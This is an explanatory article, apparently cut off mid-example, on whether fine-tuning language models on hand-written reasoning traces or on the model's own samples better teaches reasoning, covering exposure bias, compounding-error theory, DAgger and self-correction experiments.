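# Fine-tuning on hand-written reasoning traces versus the model's own samples

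## Traces, policies and where training text comes from

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Such a model usually does better on problems in arithmetic, logic or programming if it writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. To improve a model's traces, developers often train it further on problems with worked solutions. The solutions can come from people, a program that implements the algorithm, a different model, or the model being trained. Any of these sources can supply correct solutions, but researchers disagree about how much the source matters beyond that. In particular, they dispute whether a model learns the method shown in a correct solution that it would almost never have generated itself.

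Written steps help because a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer calculation has to run across several tokens, with partial results written down where later steps can use them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for written reasoning partly on this limit. It cites an idealised analysis in which, for an input of length n, a transformer (the standard network design for language models) can simulate any computation of t(n) steps if it may write t(n) intermediate tokens.

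### From one token to a whole trace

At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A rule that gives probabilities to the next action in a given situation is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and a language model fits the description: the action is the next token, and the situation is the prefix, meaning the problem plus all the tokens written so far. The usual symbol for the policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If $x$ is the problem and $y$ a trace of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prefix before it:

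$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. To generate text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. In this process, called free-running generation, everything in the prefix after the problem is the model's own output.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of each token of given example texts. The quantity to minimise, which Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give in an equivalent form in *Shape of Thought*, is

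$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of $N$ problems with their solutions. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote $y$, or on whether $y$ is right. Nor does it distinguish a multiplication sign from a "therefore". The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, pictures SFT accordingly as a pull towards whatever distribution the dataset happens to define, with little regard for where the model started.

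In SFT, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ inside the sum come from the dataset, a setup called teacher forcing. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that however wrong the model's prediction is at one position, the next position still receives the correct token as input. In free-running generation, the model's own tokens become its input, including any mistakes. The gap between the prefixes seen in training and those the model produces itself is known as exposure bias, and the worry is that small errors compound over a long trace.

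### One problem, three traces

Take a shop with 23 boxes of 17 pens each. It sells 48 pens. How many are left? A person who finds this easy might write:

> 23 × 17 − 48 = 343

A program that multiplies and subtracts digit by digit might print:

> 7 × 3 = 21, write 1, carry 2. 7 × 2 = 14, plus 2 is 16. First row: 161. 1 × 3 = 3. 1 × 2 = 2. Second row, shifted: 230. 161 + 230 = 391. Units: 11 − 8 = 3, borrow 1. Tens: 9 − 1 − 4 = 4. Hundreds: 3. Answer: 343.

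And a model left to itself might split the 23 into 20 and 3:

> 20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 51, 340 + 51 = 391, 391 − 48 = 343

All three are correct. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an expert's solution is only one of several valid paths through a problem, while the model generates according to its own policy. Real datasets show similar contrasts. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) includes a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, that asks for the distance between two points. The human solution is one line of algebra, followed by a remark that the numbers form a Pythagorean triple. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 names the theorem, states the general formula, substitutes the coordinates and simplifies line by line. Across the algebra problems in the paper's training set, the human solutions averaged 162 tokens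 and GPT-4's averaged 327.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns the seven tokens of the terse human line the probabilities 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The minus sign gets only 0.05 because after "23 × 17" the model nearly always writes an equals sign and works out the product, a step the human writer skipped. The token 343 gets 0.4 because the model must produce it without first writing 391. Suppose also that the model assigns 0.6 to every token of the digit-by-digit trace and 0.75 to every token of its own route.

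| Trace | Tokens | Probability of the whole trace | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse human line | 7 | 0.0035 | 2.24 |
| Digit-by-digit program | 82 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.67 |
| Model's own route | 23 | 0.0013 | 1.33 |

The probability of the whole trace is a poor measure of how natural a text is for a model, since every extra token makes the product smaller. By that column the terse line beats the model's own route. Perplexity corrects for length. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) gives the standard definition, the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood:

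$$\text{perplexity}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the SFT loss is a sum of surprisals, so a text with high perplexity also has a high loss per token at the start of training. In the terse line, the minus sign alone contributes 3.0 of a total of 5.7. According to *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, training moves the model towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the model was to generate it. Most of what the model learns from the human line, then, would be about skipping a step.

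Text with the same meaning can vary in perplexity. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and then paraphrase its own answers. They sorted the versions by perplexity under a small model, Mistral-7B. The low group averaged 2.20 and the high group 5.58, though the content was meant to be the same. Correct and incorrect solutions can also have nearly the same perplexity. When Chandra and colleagues began to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, its loss on human solutions to MATH problems started at 0.86. On solutions from a much larger Gemma model, the loss started at 0.57 where the final answers were right and at 0.58 where they were wrong.

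Human prose shows the same tendency outside mathematics. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal narratives had an average perplexity of 22.8 under the small model GPT-2, and 17.7 after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote them. Two other systems lowered it less, to 20.7 and 21.8.

Perplexity measures how close a text is to what a particular model would write, so it varies between models, and low perplexity does not mean the writing is good. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage that only repeated itself and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence in which the word "carrot" modified "sound" had the highest. Short texts, including terse human solutions, also tend to have high perplexity because they give the model little context.

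### Whose text is it?

On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, in its current state and given the prompt it will be used with. Training text from any other source is off-policy. Thinking Machines compares learning from off-policy text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won.

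Off-model is a narrower term for off-policy text that a different model wrote. The table below lists the common sources roughly from farthest to nearest.

| Source of the trace | Off-policy | Off-model |
|---|---|---|
| A person | yes | no, since no model wrote it |
| A program that runs the algorithm | yes | no, for the same reason |
| A model from an unrelated family | yes | yes |
| A larger model from the same family | yes | yes |
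| The same model, given a hint | yes | no |
| The same model, unaided | no | no |

The order is a rule of thumb, and it is unreliable in the middle. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, collected long traces from eleven reasoning models and computed their average surprisal under several smaller models. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, traces from Magistral-Small were nearest, at 0.55 per token, and traces from GPT-OSS-20B were farthest, at 1.36, which correspond to perplexities of about 1.7 and 3.9. Neither source is a Qwen model. Traces from Qwen-3-8B, a newer model in the student's own family, scored 0.65, so they were farther away than Magistral's. Model family is evidently a weak guide to distance, and measuring the distance directly is more reliable.

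When a model works through the pen problem with the reference solution in its prompt, the text it writes is off-policy. Its weights are the same, but it conditions on information it will not have in use. nrehiew discusses a training method that compares a model with a copy of itself that has the reference solution in its prompt. The two still give very similar probabilities for most tokens. The larger gaps can fall on stylistic words such as "wait" or "alright", while the probabilities of mathematical terms differ least.

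The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes an experiment that prompted several models to talk like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers under a normal prompt. This data was off-policy, because the models would hardly ever have produced it under the normal prompt, but it was not off-model, because each model had written its own training set. The models lost little or no ability, except on an instruction-following test that directly penalises the pirate style. A pirate-style solution to the pen problem might well have high perplexity and still reach the answer through 340 and 51, since a change of voice need not change the method. A finding about text from other models therefore need not hold for all off-policy text.

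A fixed dataset of a model's own samples does not stay on-policy for long during training. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B without altering its probabilities, then ran SFT on the same model with those answers. Performance on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests this may happen because any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the distribution it came from, so training on it shifts the model a little and the rest of the dataset no longer comes from the current policy. To remain on-policy, a developer has to keep drawing new samples as the model changes.

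### Right answer, valid trace, procedure carried out

A model can succeed on the pen problem in three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The simplest is giving the correct final answer, 343. A program can check this by comparing two numbers, which is why most experiments report it and little else.

A trace is valid if every step is correct for the problem it accompanies. Nwadike and colleagues define correctness by the rules of the domain, and also require the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can reach the correct answer without being valid. Chandra and colleagues give the example of counting the ways a student can choose four courses out of six, with English compulsory and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The correct count is 9. A Gemma model reached 9 by listing three programmes that contain both mathematics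 courses and then, on a literal reading of its steps, counting the same three programmes twice more. When the researchers read ten of that model's correct-answer traces by hand, they judged four fundamentally flawed. The sample is tiny, but it shows that checking only the answer can let such traces through.

A trace can also pass as valid and still end in a wrong number, at least where the check is incomplete. For example, the automatic checker in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests synthetic grade-school problems in four ways but does not check which operation combines two quantities.

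In the most demanding sense, the model carries out the procedure its trace shows, so the written steps produce the answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace "faithful" if it reflects the information the model relied on, and they suggest altering a step to see whether the answer changes to match. Changing "carry 2" to "carry 3" in the digit-by-digit trace should make the first row 171, the product 401 and the answer 353. A model that still answers 343 was getting its answer some other way, even if every step of its original trace was valid. A faithful trace can also be wrong, because a model may really follow a bad method.

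Developers have good reasons to want to influence the procedure, and writing the steps by hand is the most direct way to do it. The digit-by-digit method works for numbers of any length, while the split into 340 and 51 is convenient mainly because 23 is small. Steps in a known format are easy to inspect, and a program can verify every carry. Chandra and colleagues note that researchers treat human solutions as the gold standard because people have written and verified them with care. nrehiew, who favours on-policy methods, still considers SFT on outside examples the right tool when the format of a model's output has to change drastically at the start.

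The most practical reason to use traces from another source is that a model cannot supply correct ones for problems it never solves. On Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, the base models that Chandra and colleagues tested scored zero without worked examples in the prompt. To address this difficulty, Miao and colleagues designed a training method that gives the expert's solution more weight the less often the model's own attempts pass the check. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 27.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with this adjustment and 25.5% without it.

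A trace that is correct and easy to inspect may still contain prefixes that the student model would seldom produce on its own. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore requires a training trace to be both correct and reachable by the student, because the student's ability to reproduce a step depends on whether it can reliably generate everything before it.

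## The distribution-mismatch argument, premise by premise

The main argument against hand-authored traces starts from the prefixes in them that a student would seldom reach on its own. It ends in a prediction about errors and rests on four premises:

1. SFT lowers the model's error on prefixes that the author of the traces wrote.
2. In use, the model continues prefixes that it wrote itself.
3. Low error on the author's prefixes does not guarantee low error on the model's own.
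4. Flawless traces contain no slips, so they never show how to recover from one.

If all four premises hold, errors can compound. After one error, the model has to continue from a prefix unlike any in its training data, where another error is more likely, and the data contains no examples of recovering from a mistake.

Nobody disputes where the prefixes come from, since that follows from how teacher forcing and free-running generation work. The disagreement is over how much harm the difference does and whether more expert data would remove it. Shen and colleagues argue that SFT implicitly marks everything before the current token as correct, so a model that makes an error continues as though the error were correct. Their position paper offers no experiment on this point.

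### One slip in the pen problem

Suppose a model fine-tuned on flawless traces splits the 23 boxes into 20 and 3, then gets the small product wrong:

> 20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 41, 340 + 41 = 381, 381 − 48 = 333

The addition and subtraction are both correct for the numbers they start from, but the answer is 333 instead of 343. During training, the model may have given 41 a fair probability after "3 × 17 =". Teacher forcing would still have put 51 in the prefix, and the next tokens to predict would have been "340 + 51". So the model was never trained to predict what follows "3 × 17 = 41". Writing "no, that is 51" would correct the answer, but flawless traces don't contain corrections like this.

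A slip can do harm in two ways. Correct later steps may carry the wrong number through to the answer, as they do here. This would happen even if the model were as accurate after the slip as before it. The slip might also make new errors more likely, say in the subtraction. Only this increase in new errors would be evidence that unfamiliar prefixes make a model worse.

A fall in accuracy on longer problems therefore proves little. If every step is right with the same probability $p$, and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing $T$ steps is $p^T$. At 99% per step, that is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$:

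$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Longer traces are therefore harder for any model that makes mistakes, regardless of who wrote its training data.

### How a small error rate becomes a quadratic loss

The mathematics of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, the study of how to train a policy from an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. SFT on expert traces is one case. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on behaviour cloning's losses that grows with the square of task length.

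Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. Take a task of $T$ steps and a learner that makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is still on the expert's path. Assume the worst about what happens next: after its first error the learner never finds its way back, and it loses every remaining step. For the first error to fall at step $t$, the learner must get $t-1$ steps right and then one wrong, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. It then loses $T-t+1$ steps, counting the wrong one. The expected loss is the sum over all the places where the first error could fall:

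$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\,(T-t+1)$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ is at most 1, so the sum is at most $\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is at most $\varepsilon T^2$. The learner also cannot lose more than $T$ steps, so the loss is at most $\min(T, \varepsilon T^2)$.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the sum gives these figures:

| Length of task | Steps lost with no recovery | Steps lost with immediate recovery | Quadratic bound |
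|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the learner never recovers from a mistake, making the task ten times as long increases the loss about seventyfold. Once the loss approaches the whole task, it can grow no faster than the task's length. If the learner recovers immediately, it loses only the wrong steps, so the loss grows in proportion to length.

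The full theorem does not need the assumption that errors are independent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it in terms of $J(\pi)$, the expected total cost of running a policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ at an average rate $\varepsilon$, measured in the states the expert visits, then

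$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

They also cite a case from Kääriäinen (2006) in which the loss really does grow this way. A learner predicts each output in a sequence from the previous correct output and errs at rate $\varepsilon$. When it has to use its own previous output instead, its expected number of mistakes can be

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

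Suppose a sequence uses only two symbols, and each slip flips every later output until another slip flips them back. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip, 100 steps will contain about 29 wrong outputs on average.

The theorem and the example both assume a policy with a given error rate. They don't show that training on demonstrations would produce such a policy, so they don't show that SFT will do this badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, behaviour cloning performs as well as the expert after seeing a single demonstration.

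The theorem also counts every disagreement with the expert as an error, which is too strict for written reasoning. If the model writes an equals sign after "23 × 17", where the terse human solution has a minus sign, it has reached a prefix that no terse trace contains, but it can still work out 391 and go on to 343. Getting the right answer depends on how often the model departs from the expert in a way it cannot repair, which may be far less often than it disagrees with the expert.

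### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the learner's states, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do in them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert's behaviour and train a first policy to copy it.
2. Run the learner's policy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
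3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the data so far and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

The expert may also take some of the actions while the learner's policy is running, since the earliest policies make many mistakes and reach states that later ones will never visit. Ross and colleagues found that handing control to the learner right after the first round often worked best. They tried DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier methods on the two games.

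In the pen problem, DAgger would let the model write "3 × 17 = 41" and then ask the expert for the next token. The expert's reply would go into the training set as an example of how to continue after that error, which an ordinary collection of solutions doesn't contain.

The guarantee depends on how costly one mistake is if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $u$ be the largest increase in total cost that a single wrong action can cause under that condition. If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states the learner itself visits, then

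$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof compares the learner with a series of hybrid policies. In the first hybrid, the learner acts at every step except the last, when the expert takes over. In each later hybrid, the expert takes over one step earlier, until the expert acts at every step. Each change replaces one learner action with an expert action. The two actions differ with average probability $\varepsilon$, and when they differ the extra cost is at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ replacements gives the bound.

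The number $u$ measures how hard mistakes are to repair. If the expert can repair any mistake in two extra steps, a 100-step task with a 1% error rate loses at most two steps. If a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this worst case is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their setting, each state is a separate entry in a table, so learning about one state doesn't help in another. No algorithm in this setting can beat quadratic growth on every problem, even if it can query the expert as it learns.

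Whether a model can recover from a mistake in a reasoning trace depends partly on the trace's format. A model cannot erase a token, so it has to write a correction. In free prose, it can write "no, that is 51" in a few tokens and still reach the right answer. The digit-by-digit program has no instruction for crossing out a carry, so a model that keeps strictly to its format cannot correct a wrong one. Rigid, easily checked traces may therefore be the kind in which a mistake does the most damage.

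DAgger also needs an expert to label thousands of flawed prefixes, which is tedious for a person and impossible for a program that can only run from the start. On-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger, uses a teacher model as the expert. The linear bound is useful only if the learner can reach a low error rate on its own states, and a policy that copies the expert well on clean prefixes may lack the capacity to handle all the flawed ones too.

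### The objection from log loss

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra raised the main theoretical objection in 2024. They showed that behaviour cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer, provided that it uses the log loss (as SFT does), some policy in the learner's class matches the expert exactly, and the total reward for a task stays within a fixed limit. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning for language models.

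The SFT loss is the negative sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so lowering it raises the product of those probabilities, which is the probability of the whole trace. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the policy that makes the complete expert traces most probable, even though the loss is computed token by token. This is maximum likelihood estimation, for which statisticians have long had guarantees.

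The guarantees use the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each possible trace $y$:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the expert's traces and $\hat P$ that of the traces the student writes when it runs alone. Suppose the student's weights can take $|\Pi|$ different settings, one of which reproduces the expert, and that training uses $n$ expert traces. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

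$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the traces. With a million possible policies, 10,000 traces and $\delta$ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, so the distance is at most about 0.06. If a grader scores each complete trace between 0 and 1, for example by whether the answer is right, the student's average score is at most about 0.06 below the expert's.

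The result does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, because the two theorems make different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell allow a penalty of up to 1 at every step, so the maximum total penalty grows with the task's length, $T$. Scoring the whole trace once removes that factor of $T$. Ross and Bagnell's theorem also fixes the error rate per step, whereas under the log loss the error per token can fall as traces get longer. Longer traces supply more tokens to learn from, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training at one position can help at the others.

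This weakens the claim that low error on the author's prefixes guarantees nothing about error on the model's own. The claim holds for the error rate per token, but not for the total log loss. If a student's total loss on expert traces is nearly as low as the expert's own would be, the traces it writes on its own must closely resemble the expert's. The student would also rarely make mistakes the expert wouldn't, so the lack of recovery examples would hardly matter.

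### When no setting of the weights matches the expert

This reassuring result depends on the student being able to represent the expert. In their 2025 paper, Rohatgi and colleagues, including Foster and Block, consider misspecification, the case in which no policy in the student's class matches the expert. They show that error can then grow with length again.

Suppose the best available policy is within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert. On some problems, SFT instead produces a policy whose squared distance is around $\varepsilon^2 T$, up to a constant factor and a ceiling, where $T$ is the trace length in tokens. If the best policy has a squared distance of 0.0001, a thousand-token trace could raise this to about 0.1, which takes the distance itself from 0.01 to about 0.3. On these problems, training on more data of the same kind will not produce the best policy.

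Minimizing the log loss can select the wrong policy, as an extreme case shows. Suppose an expert skips a step in one trace out of a thousand, and a student policy matches the expert everywhere else but gives the skip zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such trace makes the loss of this nearly perfect policy infinite. Any policy that gives the skip some small probability will have a lower loss, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

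Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a better objective would help. A method that compares the probabilities of whole traces, and limits how much any single trace can count, keeps the error from growing with length. But it requires a search over pairs of competing policies that is impractical for large models. With any method built from separate losses for each token, the error grows in proportion to length in the worst case. That case is rather artificial, because its best policy differs from the expert by an amount that shrinks exponentially with length. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that token-by-token training avoids this growth, but we can infer little from it about how much the error grows on ordinary problems.

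Misspecification also changes which errors a student should try to avoid. According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with its environment to learn which ones compound. A fixed set of expert traces for the pen problem, for example, cannot show whether a slip in the small product is easier to recover from than one in the final subtraction.

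A small model copying an expert usually resembles the misspecified case. Rohatgi and colleagues' examples of misspecification include distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student and representing a complex distribution with a model of limited capacity. Experts also do some steps in their heads. The person who wrote "23 × 17 − 48 = 343" worked out 391 without writing it down. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so once the numbers are large enough, no setting of its weights lets it skip such steps reliably. Sinha and colleagues found that even Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers when it had to answer immediately. The steps that experts leave out are therefore a likely source of misspecification for a small student.

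In the digit-by-digit trace, by contrast, each token follows from a few earlier ones by a rule that a small transformer can represent, so a student may well be able to match the program exactly. Foster, Block and Misra's objection is strongest for traces like this. The mismatch argument is too broad if it implies that training on fully written-out program traces is as likely to fail as training on terse human ones.

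Real fine-tuning doesn't fit either case exactly, because training pretrained weights on a few thousand traces will reach only policies fairly near the starting point, even if the network could in principle represent the expert. The reassuring bound is also useless at this scale if it is calculated by counting the possible settings of the weights. A network with two billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings, and it would take more than 40 billion traces for the bound to rule anything out. Finding out how much errors compound in language models requires experiments.

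### Do models err more after their own errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that involves almost no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main experiments, they used Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

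All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half the runs to contain an error. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so errors accumulated faster than a fixed error rate would predict.

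The longer context alone could explain the decline, regardless of the errors in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was below its starting value, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

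The two effects responded differently to scale. The largest models in the test, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

This supports the claim that accuracy on clean prefixes is a poor guide to accuracy on flawed ones. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the experiment did not compare models trained on expert traces with models trained on their own, and the histories were artificial. In the mismatch argument, a flawed prefix does harm because the model has seen nothing like it. Sinha and colleagues instead suggest that models continue a context in the most likely way, as they do when they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, and that the most likely continuation of a string of errors is another error. If that is right, adding flawed prefixes to the training data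 would help only if correct steps followed them.

Prompting models to use a chain of thought was not enough to fix the problem, because accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose. The researchers worried that the altered answers no longer agreed with the reasoning beside them, so they tried histories with program-generated reasoning that matched the answers, and the effect remained.

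Reasoning models did not show this effect. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task and may weaken the tendency to continue the context. The set-up also removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and in the new turn they did not refer back to their old answers. Limiting how much history ordinary models could see also made them more accurate, which suggests that the second reason explains at least part of the result.

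That matters for the pen problem, where "3 × 17 = 41" stays in the prefix. Noticing a slip in the middle of a trace is a different skill from ignoring a wrong answer from an earlier turn.

Another of their tests is more relevant to long traces. They measured the largest number of additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, this time with no limit on written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 without written steps could complete no more than six, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, completed over 100. Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 test, reached 2,176. If accuracy were constant and the model made no corrections, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. Either errors had become extremely rare or the model was correcting them, and in both cases compounding did not prevent a very long calculation.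 Sums are an easy case because a transformer can in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, but reasoning models also did far better at multiplying chains of matrices, which is harder to do in parallel.

The evidence from outside the laboratory task is less rigorous. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one such failure, an agent looking for a product kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in these tasks is subjective.

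### Recovery from collected corrections

If flawless traces never show recovery, a developer could add traces that do. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. The model solved a problem, received a prompt saying that there might be an error, and tried again. Before any training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model changed many more correct answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

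The researchers collected many such double attempts from the model and built two kinds of training set. One kept only those in which the first attempt was wrong and the second was right. The other paired wrong attempts with correct solutions to the same problem. They also made a version of each with added examples in which both attempts were correct, to discourage needless changes.

| Training data for SFT | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
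|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong attempts paired with solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong attempts paired with solutions, plus correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The best of these gained 1.8 points from its second attempt, mostly because it turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it corrected barely changed.

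Kumar and colleagues then measured how often the model corrected first attempts during training. They used fixed first attempts from the original model and new ones from the model at each point in training. The correction rate rose on the fixed attempts, even for problems outside the training set, but fell substantially on the model's own new attempts.

This experiment comes closest of those here to testing the mismatch argument on a language model, because the task stayed the same and only the source of the prefix varied. The gap was also small compared with that of hand-written data, since the mistakes in the training set came from an earlier version of the same model. Even so, they were different enough that learning to fix them did not carry over to the later version's mistakes. Corrections of mistakes made by a person or another model would presumably transfer no better, though Kumar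 and colleagues did not test that.

Mismatched prefixes do not explain every result in the table. The model in the last row never changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. It had learned to give a good first answer and then leave it alone, a failure the researchers call behaviour collapse. Simple reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tended to produce the same failure, even though every mistake in the training data came from the current model.

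Their solution, SCoRe, therefore trained the model on its own attempts, in two stages meant to prevent the collapse. The first stage used reinforcement learning to improve the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. The second stage trained both attempts and gave a bonus for improving from the first to the second. On MATH, this raised the net effect of a second attempt by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of about 4.4.

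## Whether the model carries out the procedure its trace describes

Kumar and colleagues judged each second attempt by its final answer. A developer who writes out every carry by hand usually wants more than a correct answer, because a method that works for numbers of any length is an advantage only if the model follows it. Researchers have built artificial tasks in which a program can check every written step, to find out whether models learn a procedure from correct traces.

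### Signs that a model has learned a procedure

If a model has learned the procedure in its training traces, its own traces on new problems should be valid. If a written step is changed, such as a carry in the pen problem, the answer should change to match. The model should also handle problems that need more steps than any in its training set.

Any of these signs can mislead on its own, so the case is strong only when they appear together. A model may write a valid trace but compute its answer some other way, or it may solve longer problems by a method it never writes down.

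A correct answer does not establish that the model carried out the procedure its trace describes. Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from two other routes to a correct answer: memorisation, which reproduces text from training, and what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations between tokens. A model that has seen only three word problems of some type may have to work out the fourth, but after 10,000 it may answer the next from familiarity.

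They define reasoning as a search in which each step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far. This suggests also checking whether the model writes more steps when the problem needs more, as a model that follows such a procedure should.

### Word problems with a step checker

Tian Ye and colleagues created iGSM, a generator of synthetic grade-school math problems, to study how models learn multi-step reasoning. They concluded that their models had learned to reason and plan. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tests that conclusion with the same generator. One of its problems is roughly as follows. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

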